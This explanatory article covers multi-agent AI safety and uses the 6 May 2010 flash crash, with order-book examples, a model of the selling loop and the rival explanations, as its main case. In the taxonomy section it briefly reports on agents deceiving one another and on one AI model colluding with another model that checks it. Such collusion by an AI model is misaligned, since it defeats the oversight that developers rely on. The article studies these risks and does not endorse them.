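# Multi-agent safety and the lessons of the 2010 flash crash

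## What a multi-agent failure is

A multi-agent failure is harm that comes from the interaction of several automated systems and would not occur if each ran alone. For example, if one self-driving car pulls to the right for an ambulance, as American rules require, and another pulls to the left, as Indian rules require, the ambulance cannot get past them even though each program does what its maker intended.

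Multi-agent safety is the study of such failures and how to prevent them. Its best-documented case, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, predates today's AI. Trading algorithms belonging to many firms reacted to one another while US share prices plunged. Researchers now use the crash as a reference point for studying agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

The ambulance example comes from an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, extra training on driving rules, one on the American convention and the other on the Indian one. A third model described traffic scenes to both, and each copy chose what its car should do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Because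 the researchers built the clash into the training, the results don't measure how often it would happen on real roads. They do show that two models can fail together when neither has broken the rules it learned.

### Agents, operators and developers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as placing orders or sending messages, with little human input at each step. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, and may be different from the developer, who built the underlying model. If a shop lets an agent bargain with its suppliers, the shop is the operator and the company that trained the language model is the developer. Simpler programs have operators too, and much of the evidence on multi-agent failure concerns trading and pricing algorithms that follow fairly simple rules.

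When one operator runs many agents, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, they may block one another's way, but the operator can test the whole fleet beforehand, read every log and switch everything off. No one can do this when the agents belong to different operators. Each operator sees only its own agent's records and pursues its own ends, as trading firms do in a market.

A fault inside one system is not a multi-agent failure just because it harms others. A trading program with a misplaced decimal point may sell shares at a tenth of their value and cost other people money, but the mistake would exist even if no other program did. Hammond and colleagues exclude from their study any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Real events often mix the two kinds of failure, because one program's error may do little damage until other programs react to it. A rough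 test is how much of the harm would have occurred if the other programs had not reacted.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers, wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation in AI. They sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

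Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. Having the same goal means ranking all outcomes in the same order, so two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not qualify. The two cars' goals are similar enough to count, because each car would lose far more in a collision than it could gain by pushing ahead.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Economists say such an outcome is off the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits are examples, but conflict can also be more mundane. An AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, leaving other diners without a table. Hammond and colleagues also cite GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language-model agents share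 a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The researchers tested fifteen models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only about 54 per cent of runs.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is competing sellers keeping prices high at the buyers' expense. It could also happen in safety work, where a developer uses one AI model to check another and relies on the two not to help each other.

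Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse. In those cases, the agents' goals are themselves at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents can pursue those goals more effectively.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven risk factors in addition to the three failure modes. These are conditions that make a failure more likely regardless of the agents' goals. The paper acknowledges that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete.

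- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, and so misjudge, deceive or fight one another.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in their connections, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training methods and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops or unpredictable swings.
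- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make promises that others have reason to believe, and so miss gains from cooperation.
- Emergent agency: a group of harmless agents acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

Their table of case studies lists the flash crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under none of the three failure modes. This is because the failure modes describe agents that pursue their goals competently, while failures that stem from weakness or incompetence go under the risk factors. Their account of the crash centres on a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. The loop amplifies when each round is larger than the last. They add that algorithms with similar strategies, acting on similar signals,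 may all sell at the same moment.

One could also argue that the crash was a conflict failure. Traders who rush to sell because others are selling may get worse prices than if everyone had waited, which is the pattern of a social dilemma. Economists still disagree about who sold in 2010 and why, so it is unclear whether the crash fits this pattern.

### From software faults to systemic risk

Computer scientists discussed failures of this kind well before language models existed. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Jeffrey Mogul used "emergent behavior" to mean behaviour of a complex system that is hard to predict from its components. He expected unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grew larger and more connected. According to Rushby's lecture slides, *Emergent Misbehavior*, most of Mogul's examples came from operating systems and networks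 and concerned losses of performance and fairness.

The objection that these failures are ordinary bugs under a grander name has real force against Mogul's operating systems, but much less against a market. Gomez (2009), a student reviewer in *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of coursework at Brown University, argued that someone designs a piece of software with the whole of it in view, so a designer who fails to foresee its behaviour has built a faulty system. But Gomez made an exception for ants and drivers, who each decide for themselves without a view of the whole. Agents of different operators are in the same position as the drivers, because nobody designed the system they form together. Rushby partly agreed with the objection. He thought "unexpected" was probably the better word, though he saw some use in treating such failures as a separate kind in sufficiently complicated settings.

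David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought the question into AI safety. It classifies failures that can occur among several AI systems even when no designer meant them to conflict. As Hammond and colleagues summarise it, Manheim started from over-optimisation, in which a system pursues its measure of success so hard that its behaviour departs from what its designer wanted, for example after conditions change or where the measurement contains errors. He granted that there were valid arguments for seeing a single dominant AI as the greater threat to human survival, but argued that multi-agent failures deserved immediate attention because companies were already deploying narrower systems widely. Researchers still draw on the paper, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites it.

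According to Hammond and colleagues, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) framed catastrophic risk in terms of which people delegate which tasks to AI systems and what responsibilities come with doing so. The 2025 taxonomy deliberately covers more modest and concrete cases than Critch and Krueger's catastrophic scenarios.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, narrows the field to systemic risks, which it defines as those that could seriously impair a large part of a system of people and technology, or do serious damage to social values, assets or goods. Two cars that block an ambulance would be a multi-agent failure but not a systemic one. The study names 17 risks in seven categories, concerning communication, the start-up of a system, its long-run behaviour, the exit of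 agents, coalitions, shared resources and growing complexity. One of the 17 is that individually safe agents may form an unsafe system.

Darius and colleagues place the flash crash under herding, which they illustrate with an imagined electricity market. A favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy, and the price rises a little. Trend-following programs then buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which becomes a fresh signal to buy. Nothing in this loop pushes the price back down, so it drifts from its underlying value until a shock or profit-taking brings it down, often abruptly. The paper does not analyse the 2010 crash, which fits its scheme poorly because it counts herding among the risks that emerge after a significant period of time, and the crash took minutes.

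Their list of 17 risks is best read as a catalogue of possibilities. It is based on a literature review and two invented scenarios, the electricity market and a welfare office. It includes no measurement of how likely any of the risks is, and it leaves prevention to later work.

### How an electronic market works

Understanding the flash crash requires some knowledge of how exchanges match orders. A modern exchange keeps an order book, a list of all unmatched orders to buy and sell. A bid is a standing order to buy at a stated price, and an offer is a standing order to sell at one. Traders add to the book with limit orders, which specify the worst price the trader will accept and stay in the book if nobody matches them. A market order specifies no price and trades at once against the best orders in the book.

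The invented order book below is for a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

| Price | Contracts offered | Contracts bid for | Bids after market makers withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.75 | 60 | | |
| 100.50 | 40 | | |
| 100.25 | 20 | | |
| 100.00 | | 20 | 4 |
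| 99.75 | | 30 | 6 |
| 99.50 | | 50 | 10 |
| 98.00 | | 100 | 100 |

If an order book has bids for 20 contracts at 100.00, 30 at 99.75 and 50 at 99.50, a market order to sell 10 contracts trades at 100.00, and the price does not move. A market order to sell 90 instead would trade 20 at 100.00, 30 at 99.75 and 40 at 99.50. The seller would get about 99.69 on average, and the last trade would be half a point below the best bid at the start. If the seller had used a limit order at 99.75, 50 contracts would have sold and the other 40 would have stayed in the book as a new offer at that price.

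Liquidity is the ability to buy or sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who post both bids and offers and hope to earn the gap between them, here 0.25 per contract. They lose money if the price falls while they hold contracts they have just bought, so they may cancel their bids when they fear a fall. The last column of the table shows the book after they have withdrawn four-fifths of the volume in the three nearest bids. When the same 90-contract order arrives, only 20 contracts sell near the old price and the remaining 70 sell at 98.00. The price falls by two points, four times as far as before.

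Many market makers are high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with almost none. Such a firm can cancel its orders in a fraction of a second. It can also absorb little of a large sale, because it wants to quickly resell whatever it buys.

Adding one more program is enough to produce a multi-agent failure. In the example with the full book, a second operator could tell its algorithm to sell 20 contracts whenever the price drops by half a point, a common precaution against larger losses. The first operator's order for 90 contracts brings the price down to 99.50 and leaves only 10 bids there. The second algorithm then sells 10 contracts at that price and 10 more at 98.00. Together the programs move the price by two points, although each follows its instructions exactly. The first program alone would have moved it by half a point,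 and the second alone would not have traded.

A fall of this kind can spread to other markets. Suppose the futures contract drops to 98.00 in Chicago while a fund holding the shares of the same index still trades at 100.00 in New York. Other traders can buy the contract, sell the fund and keep most of the difference, which is called arbitrage. Their buying raises the contract's price and their selling lowers the fund's, until the two are close again. Arbitrage usually keeps linked markets in line, but it can also carry a sudden drop in Chicago to New York within moments.

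## The flash crash of 6 May 2010, step by step

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and US share prices fell with it. By about 3 p.m., a quarter of an hour later, most prices were back to normal. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the share markets, reconstructed the day's trading. They published early results on 18 May in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* and a fuller account on 30 September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

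The staff described two crises, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. Researchers still dispute what caused the crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

### The market before 2:32 p.m.

Investors had worried about Greece's debts since the morning. The yearly cost of insuring a million dollars of Greek government debt against default rose from about $84,000 the day before to about $94,000. Shortly after 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing over the next month, had risen 22.5 per cent since the opening, to about its average level for 2009, when the financial crisis was still unsettling markets.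 In their May report, the CFTC and SEC staff said that up to that point it had been a significant but not extraordinary day of falling prices.

The order books had also become thinner. The value of bids in the E-mini's book fell by 55 per cent, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Bids for SPY, a fund that holds the shares of the S&P 500 and trades like a single share, fell by 20 per cent, from about $275 million to $220 million. Since about 1 p.m., sharp price moves on the New York Stock Exchange had been triggering unusually often a safeguard that briefly slows trading in the affected share.

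### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it already owned. The order was worth about one and a half times all the bids then in the order book. New bids normally arrive as old ones trade, so the market could absorb a sale of that size, but only with time or a great many new buyers.

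The regulators did not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Overland Park, Kansas, according to a New York Times article reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays Capital, the developer, had supplied the widely used selling algorithm, but Waddell & Reed, the operator, chose the settings.

The company chose an algorithm to carry out the sale, though it could have asked a broker to arrange the sale privately or had its own staff enter the orders by hand. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. It did this "without regard to price or time", with no minimum price and no schedule to slow it down.

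Linking sales to volume is a reasonable way to avoid swamping a market, as long as high volume means many willing buyers. Waddell & Reed had sold at least as many contracts in one day once in the previous twelve months. It used manual orders and several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that day, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Officials could not explain why the company chose a different method on 6 May, though they speculated that it had started late in the trading day. Waddell & Reed told reporters that it sold because it feared the European crisis would spread to the United States.

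### The fall in the E-mini

Investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought some of the first ones. Arbitrageurs bought others, purchasing the E-mini in Chicago and selling SPY or individual shares in New York. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first batch the algorithm sold, intending to resell quickly.

The high-frequency traders soon had a combined net holding of about 3,300 contracts, and they rarely let it exceed three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it, so they were now competing with the algorithm for buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. SPY also fell by about 3 per cent, because the arbitrageurs who bought futures were selling equivalent amounts in New York.

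High-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts in the same four minutes, more than a third of all trading. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, although long-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides based on E-mini trading records, argues that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on 3–5 May and did not cause the crash. The staff's account is compatible with the first claim, because traders who always trade heavily and hold little can add a lot of volume but very little lasting demand.

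The gap between volume and demand was widest just before the low. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which the staff compared to the children's game of hot potato.

The bids in the E-mini's order book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds, to the day's low of 1,056. By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. SPY still had about a quarter of its morning bids.

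The staff used the term "fundamental" for traders who buy or sell to change their longer-term holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about fifteen times the usual level. Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 of these, so over half of the selling came from others. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000 contracts net, roughly ten times as many as in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days. This left a gap of 30,000 contracts, far more than high-frequency traders were prepared to hold.

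### A stylised model of the selling loop

The following model shows how the algorithm's own sales could make it sell faster. It is a deliberate simplification and does not reconstruct the day's trading. Let s(t) be the number of contracts the algorithm sells in minute t, and V(t) the total number that trade in that minute. B is the volume that has nothing to do with the algorithm, which the model holds constant. High-frequency traders resell each of the algorithm's contracts k times within the same minute, so one sale adds 1 + k trades to the total:

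V(t) = B + (1 + k) s(t)

The algorithm then sells 9 per cent of that total in the next minute:

s(t+1) = 0.09 V(t)

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

s(t+1) = 0.09B + 0.09(1 + k) s(t)

Each contract sold in one minute therefore leads to 0.09(1 + k) further sales in the next. If that number is below 1, the extra sales shrink with each round, and the algorithm settles at a steady rate. Setting s(t+1) equal to s(t) gives the rate:

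s = 0.09B / [1 − 0.09(1 + k)]

Without reselling, k is 0 and the steady rate is about 0.10B. If traders resell each contract five times, it is about 0.20B. There is no steady rate once k reaches about 10.1, where 0.09(1 + k) equals 1. Above that value, each round is larger than the last, and sales grow without limit.

The table applies the model to an order to sell 75,000 contracts. In this example, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, an invented figure, and the algorithm has sold nothing before minute 1. The first six rows show how many contracts the algorithm would sell each minute if the order had no size limit.

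| | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| Minute 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |
| Minute 10 | 989 | 1,952 | 20,154 |
| Long run | 989 | 1,957 | no limit |
| Minute in which the order is complete | 76 | 40 | 10 |

When k is 5, the algorithm sells almost twice as fast as it would without reselling, even though other traders' volume has not changed. Its sales and the resale of those contracts make up more than half of the total volume. The algorithm's own sales are still exactly 9 per cent of the total, so its operator would see nothing unusual in that figure.

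The model leaves out prices and assumes that k and B never change, when both probably changed from minute to minute on 6 May. k can't be estimated from the 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders exchanged for a net gain of 200 contracts, because the burst lasted only 14 seconds and included contracts from many sellers. Other sellers also raised the volume, so the algorithm would have sold faster even if nobody had resold its contracts. A minimum price could have interrupted the loop, because the algorithm would have stopped selling once the bids fell below that price.

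### The five-second pause and the recovery

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Its software does this automatically when a trade is about to set off a chain of stop-loss orders that would move the price by more than six points, about 0.6 per cent at the time. Stop-loss orders are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. The exchange had used the same safeguard several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

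During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to rise, followed by SPY.

| | E-mini | Dow Jones average |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 1,143 | 10,712 |
| Lowest point, 2:45–2:47 | 1,056 | 9,873 |
| 2:50 p.m. | 1,096 | 10,232 |
| End of day | 1,122.5 | 10,520 |

The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. Its average rate more than doubled, from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 7,000, so the speed of its selling cannot explain the fall on its own. The number of buyers in the market mattered at least as much, and buyers returned after the pause.

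The timing suggests that the pause helped, but prices might have recovered without it. Buyers could have come back simply because the contract had become cheap. One episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The five-second pause in Chicago applied to the E-mini, and shares continued to trade in New York. Walmart's shares, for example, reached their low for the afternoon at 2:45:29, one second into the pause. The pause was separate from the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in shares and futures together after a very large fall. Those did not trigger on 6 May, even though the Dow fell to about 9.2 per cent below the previous day's close. The SEC announced circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500 only after the crash.

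### The second crisis, in individual shares

Stocks in New York kept falling for a time after E-mini futures began to recover in Chicago. The CFTC and SEC staff's May report lists when each of the 30 companies in the Dow reached its lowest price. For 27 of them, that was after E-mini trading had resumed.

Many market makers in shares had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved beyond a set limit. At about 2:45 these systems began to pause. The purpose was to give traders and risk managers time to work out what was happening before the firm risked more money. Each firm then had several things to check:

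- whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data
- how the fall affected its profits and the limits on what it could hold
- whether its systems could handle the volume of trades and orders
- whether the exchanges might later cancel some of its trades

The last point could discourage a firm from buying even at a very low price. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $10 each and resells them at $15. If the exchanges later cancel the purchase but not the sale, the firm has sold shares it does not own and may have to buy them back at $40, which would turn an apparent $5,000 profit into a $25,000 loss.

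Some firms also feared that the fall was a reaction to a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because prices were dropping across so many kinds of securities at once. Some market makers kept trading but widened the gap between their bids and offers, and others offered to trade fewer shares. A significant number withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading, but staff could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

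Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed many of the bids that other sellers depended on. Sales of the same size then moved prices much further, as in the invented order book described earlier. The Chicago pause instead stopped both buyers and sellers in the E-mini for five seconds. A private pause removes one firm's bids while everyone else can still sell, so it is hard to hold any single firm responsible for the result.

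More sell orders were arriving at the same time. Retail brokers often send small investors' orders to firms called internalisers, which trade with the customers directly instead of passing the orders to an exchange. During the fall, many internalisers instead sent most or all of these orders to the public exchanges, where they competed with everyone else's orders for the few remaining bids. Falling prices also triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which became orders to sell at any price. Like most other participants, high-frequency traders in the share markets sold more than they bought during the broad decline.

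The safeguards of separate exchanges may have made the shortage worse. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, brokers could send their orders to other exchanges, where there might be fewer bids. Some market participants argued this deepened the falls, while others thought the slower trading gave buyers time to arrive. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, another exchange, under a rule that allows this when an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. In May, CFTC and SEC staff were still investigating both possibilities and had not reached a conclusion.

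### Trades at a penny and at $100,000

In some shares and funds, the ordinary bids ran out, leaving only stub quotes, which were placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. Market makers had to post both a bid and an offer at all times, so a firm that wanted to stop trading could technically comply by posting a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000. An order to sell at any price took the best bid available, even if it was a penny, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000.

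According to the preliminary figures, 11,510 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. took place at prices at least 90 per cent below the same share's price at 2:40. Sellers in those trades received a total of $557,516 for about 3.6 million shares, or around 16 cents each. In other trades, buyers paid about $457 million for fewer than 270,000 shares at prices more than 90 per cent above their 2:40 level, an average of roughly $1,700 each.

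Many of the trades against stub quotes were short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The CFTC and SEC staff estimated that short sales made up about 70 per cent of these trades between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 per cent in the next five minutes.

Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell as low as $39.37, according to the regulators' data. That was 36 per cent below its price at 2:40 and the largest fall in the Dow. The next largest was 18 per cent, at 3M, and Travelers, an insurer, fell by only 2.3 per cent. The New York Times article in *Flash Crash report released* does not match the data for Procter & Gamble, as it names the company among those whose shares traded as low as a penny or as high as $100,000.

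More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but about 14 per cent of listed securities fell by more than 10 per cent at some point. Exchange-traded funds, such as SPY, made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more. In May the staff were considering several explanations, including that market makers in these funds could not protect themselves by trading the underlying shares while the prices of those shares were swinging so widely.

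Firms began to trade again as they finished checking their data and systems, and by about 3 p.m. most shares had returned to normal prices. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60 per cent or more above or below the security's 2:40 p.m. price. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades, many of them based on small investors' orders, in over 300 securities.

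### What investors lost

The trillion-dollar loss sometimes cited in popular accounts of the crash was a brief fall in market value, which is the latest price of each share multiplied by the number of shares in existence. Most investors did not sell during those minutes, and the value of their holdings recovered as prices did. The Dow ended the day down 3.2 per cent, but it had already fallen about 2.5 per cent by 2:30, before the large order began.

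Actual losses from selling shares were much smaller. About $57 billion of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, including about $38 billion at prices below their 2:40 level. The CFTC and SEC staff grouped those lower-priced trades by how far the price had fallen. If every trade that the exchanges didn't cancel had happened at the lowest price in its group, sellers would have received about $4.4 billion less than at 2:40 prices. This is a deliberately high estimate for the trades in the staff's tables, and it excludes losses on futures. The money also moved to the buyers, who paid that much less for the shares.

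Some investors still lost a large part of their investment, because the exchanges let stand about 87,000 trades made at between 10 and 60 per cent below the 2:40 price. Sellers got their shares back only if they had sold at more than 60 per cent below that price, so an investor who sold at 59 per cent below did not.

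## Competing explanations of the flash crash

Economists have proposed at least five explanations for the crash: one large order, high-frequency traders, broken links between markets, market makers' fear of better-informed sellers, and deliberate manipulation. These don't all explain the same thing, because what set off the fall may differ from what made it so deep. Researchers cannot rerun the crash and do not have the code of the algorithms that were trading, so they work from records of orders and trades.

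### One large order

The CFTC and SEC staff put most weight on Waddell & Reed's order to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. Many people doubted that it could have moved such a large market. The order amounted to 3.75 per cent of the about 2 million E-mini contracts traded each day, and the algorithm executing it aimed for only 9 per cent of the trading in each minute. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable". The staff's records suggest that it was more unusual than that, because they found only two one-day selling programs of the same size or larger in the previous twelve months, one of which was also Waddell & Reed's.

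A sell order's share of volume is also a poor measure of its pressure on the price when high-frequency traders' resales make up much of that volume. Comparing the order with lasting demand is more useful. In the 13 minutes before the trading pause, the algorithm's sales alone equalled about 70 per cent of fundamental buyers' net purchases.

Accounts also differed on how aggressively the algorithm sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm never submitted orders that would trade immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) cites contrary evidence from the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that about half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

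Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far an order of this size should move the price. The conventional estimate is that selling 1 per cent of a market's total value lowers prices by about 1 per cent, which implies a fall of 0.03 per cent for this order. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this rule fails in very active markets because it measures time by the calendar rather than by market events. By their calculation, one day of trading in index futures corresponds to about 225 days in a less active individual share. Selling 5 per cent of a day's futures volume is then like selling 5 per cent of the share's daily volume for 225 days in a row.

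Their formula starts from a benchmark share with $40 million of trading a day and daily price swings of 2 per cent. Selling 1 per cent of a day's volume in that share lowers its price by about 0.05 per cent. For other markets they scale the figure up or down:

predicted fall = 1 − exp[−0.0005 × (W / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 0.02)^(4/3) × Q / (0.01V)]

For 6 May 2010, the value of the order (Q) is $4.37 billion. The value of a normal day's trading in futures and shares together (V) is $293 billion, or about $264 billion in 2005 dollars (W), and the typical daily price swing (σ) is 1.07 per cent. The three scaling terms are then about 18.7, 0.43 and 1.49, which gives a predicted fall of about 0.6 per cent.

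Kyle and Obizhaeva fitted the formula to about 400,000 orders in US shares from 2001 to 2005, then applied it to five crashes.

| Event | Actual fall | Formula | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 25% | 46.4% | 1.4% |
| Crash of 1987 | 32% | 16.8% | 0.6% |
| Sales attributed to George Soros, October 1987 | 22% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale's sales, 2008 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
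| Flash crash, 2010 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The formula does far better than the conventional estimate, but it is least accurate for the flash crash, where the actual fall was more than eight times the prediction. Kyle and Obizhaeva think speed may account for the gap. The formula assumes a prudent pace, and Waddell & Reed's order was executed about fifteen times faster than comparable orders. In a related model of theirs, the temporary effect of a sale grows in proportion to its speed. Multiplying the predicted 0.61 per cent by fifteen gives about 9 per cent. The theory's prediction therefore ranges from 0.61 per cent to almost twice the actual fall, depending on how much of the speed adjustment one accepts.

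The same model may explain how the price could recover while the algorithm sold faster than it had during the fall. According to Kyle and Obizhaeva, traders take sudden heavy selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, so the price collapses as soon as they notice it. When no news arrives, the price recovers, even if the selling continues.

*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), a draft paper by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, also supports the staff's account. It draws on the full E-mini order book, which records unmatched orders as well as trades. They simulated a market with two high-frequency traders and a third agent representing everyone else. In their model, a large sale in unsettled conditions can produce a flash crash without any news, and the risk grows with the ratio of high-frequency traders to fundamental ones. They acknowledge that other models could also fit the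 data, so the simulation shows only that the staff's account is possible.

The formula's 0.6 per cent is an estimate of how far the order would have lowered prices at an ordinary pace. If it is even roughly right, most of the fall came from the speed of the sale and from how other traders reacted. If the order was instead the main cause, a fairly simple remedy would be for operators to give their selling programs a minimum price or a time limit.

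### High-frequency traders

More than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers surveyed in June 2010 named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a main cause of the market's swings on the day of the crash. The 2011 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* cites the survey.

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data to test this. They obtained records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May through the CFTC, with codes identifying the buying and selling accounts. The market has no official categories of trader, so they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. The counts below come from the 2011 version of their paper.

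| Class | How the researchers identified it | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | Same pattern as market makers, but by far the most trades | 16 |
| Market makers | Buy and sell all day while holding little | 179 |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,276 |
| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 |
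| Opportunistic traders | All others, including arbitrageurs | 5,808 |

The researchers identified high-frequency traders and market makers using only their trading on 3–5 May. An account kept its classification even if it behaved differently on 6 May, so the researchers could look for changes in behaviour that day.

The high-frequency traders accounted for about 34 per cent of volume on the first three days and 29 per cent on 6 May. Their combined net holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' did not exceed 1,500. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, and opportunistic traders bought most of the difference.

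The researchers measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell, while market makers did the opposite. High-frequency traders also traded just before others did. On 3–5 May they accounted for 34 per cent of all purchases that took up a standing offer at the best price, but 58 per cent of the last 100 contracts bought before that price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues say this fits theories of "quote sniping", in which fast traders pick off standing orders before slower traders can update them.

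As prices fell on 6 May, the statistical relationship between traders' holdings and prices changed significantly for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. The 2011 version of "The Flash Crash" (Kirilenko et al.) concluded that high-frequency traders "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but that their responses made the price swings worse. The 2017 version reports that the relationship for high-frequency traders did not change, and says that its regressions do not support causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other.

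A firm can trade in its usual pattern and still do harm, because the effect of a trading rule depends on the market around it. Suppose a firm buys whatever sellers offer until it holds 300 contracts, then sells to get back towards zero. On an ordinary afternoon, other buyers soon arrive and the firm resells at about the price it paid. On 6 May there were far more sellers than buyers, so a firm following the same rule had to push the price down to find a buyer. Because high-frequency traders were buying at first, it is hard to say that they set off the fall.

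The claim that nothing changed is open to doubt. The fall provides only about 800 seconds of data, so the study could have missed a change. In the 2011 version, a price rise of one tick (0.25 points) was associated with net purchases of about 32 contracts by high-frequency traders in the same second on 3–5 May, but only about 11 on 6 May. The researchers suggested that these traders may have been reversing direction sooner. The study also does not estimate how far the price would have fallen without them.

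If this explanation is right, heavy trading can hide how little the busiest traders can hold. A regulator monitoring each firm for unusual behaviour might also have seen nothing wrong, because the harm came from firms doing what they always did.

### Broken links between markets

If arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY stops, sellers in one market can no longer reach buyers in the other. Menkveld and Yueshen argued in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) that this happened during the crash and made it worse, though they call their evidence "suggestive".

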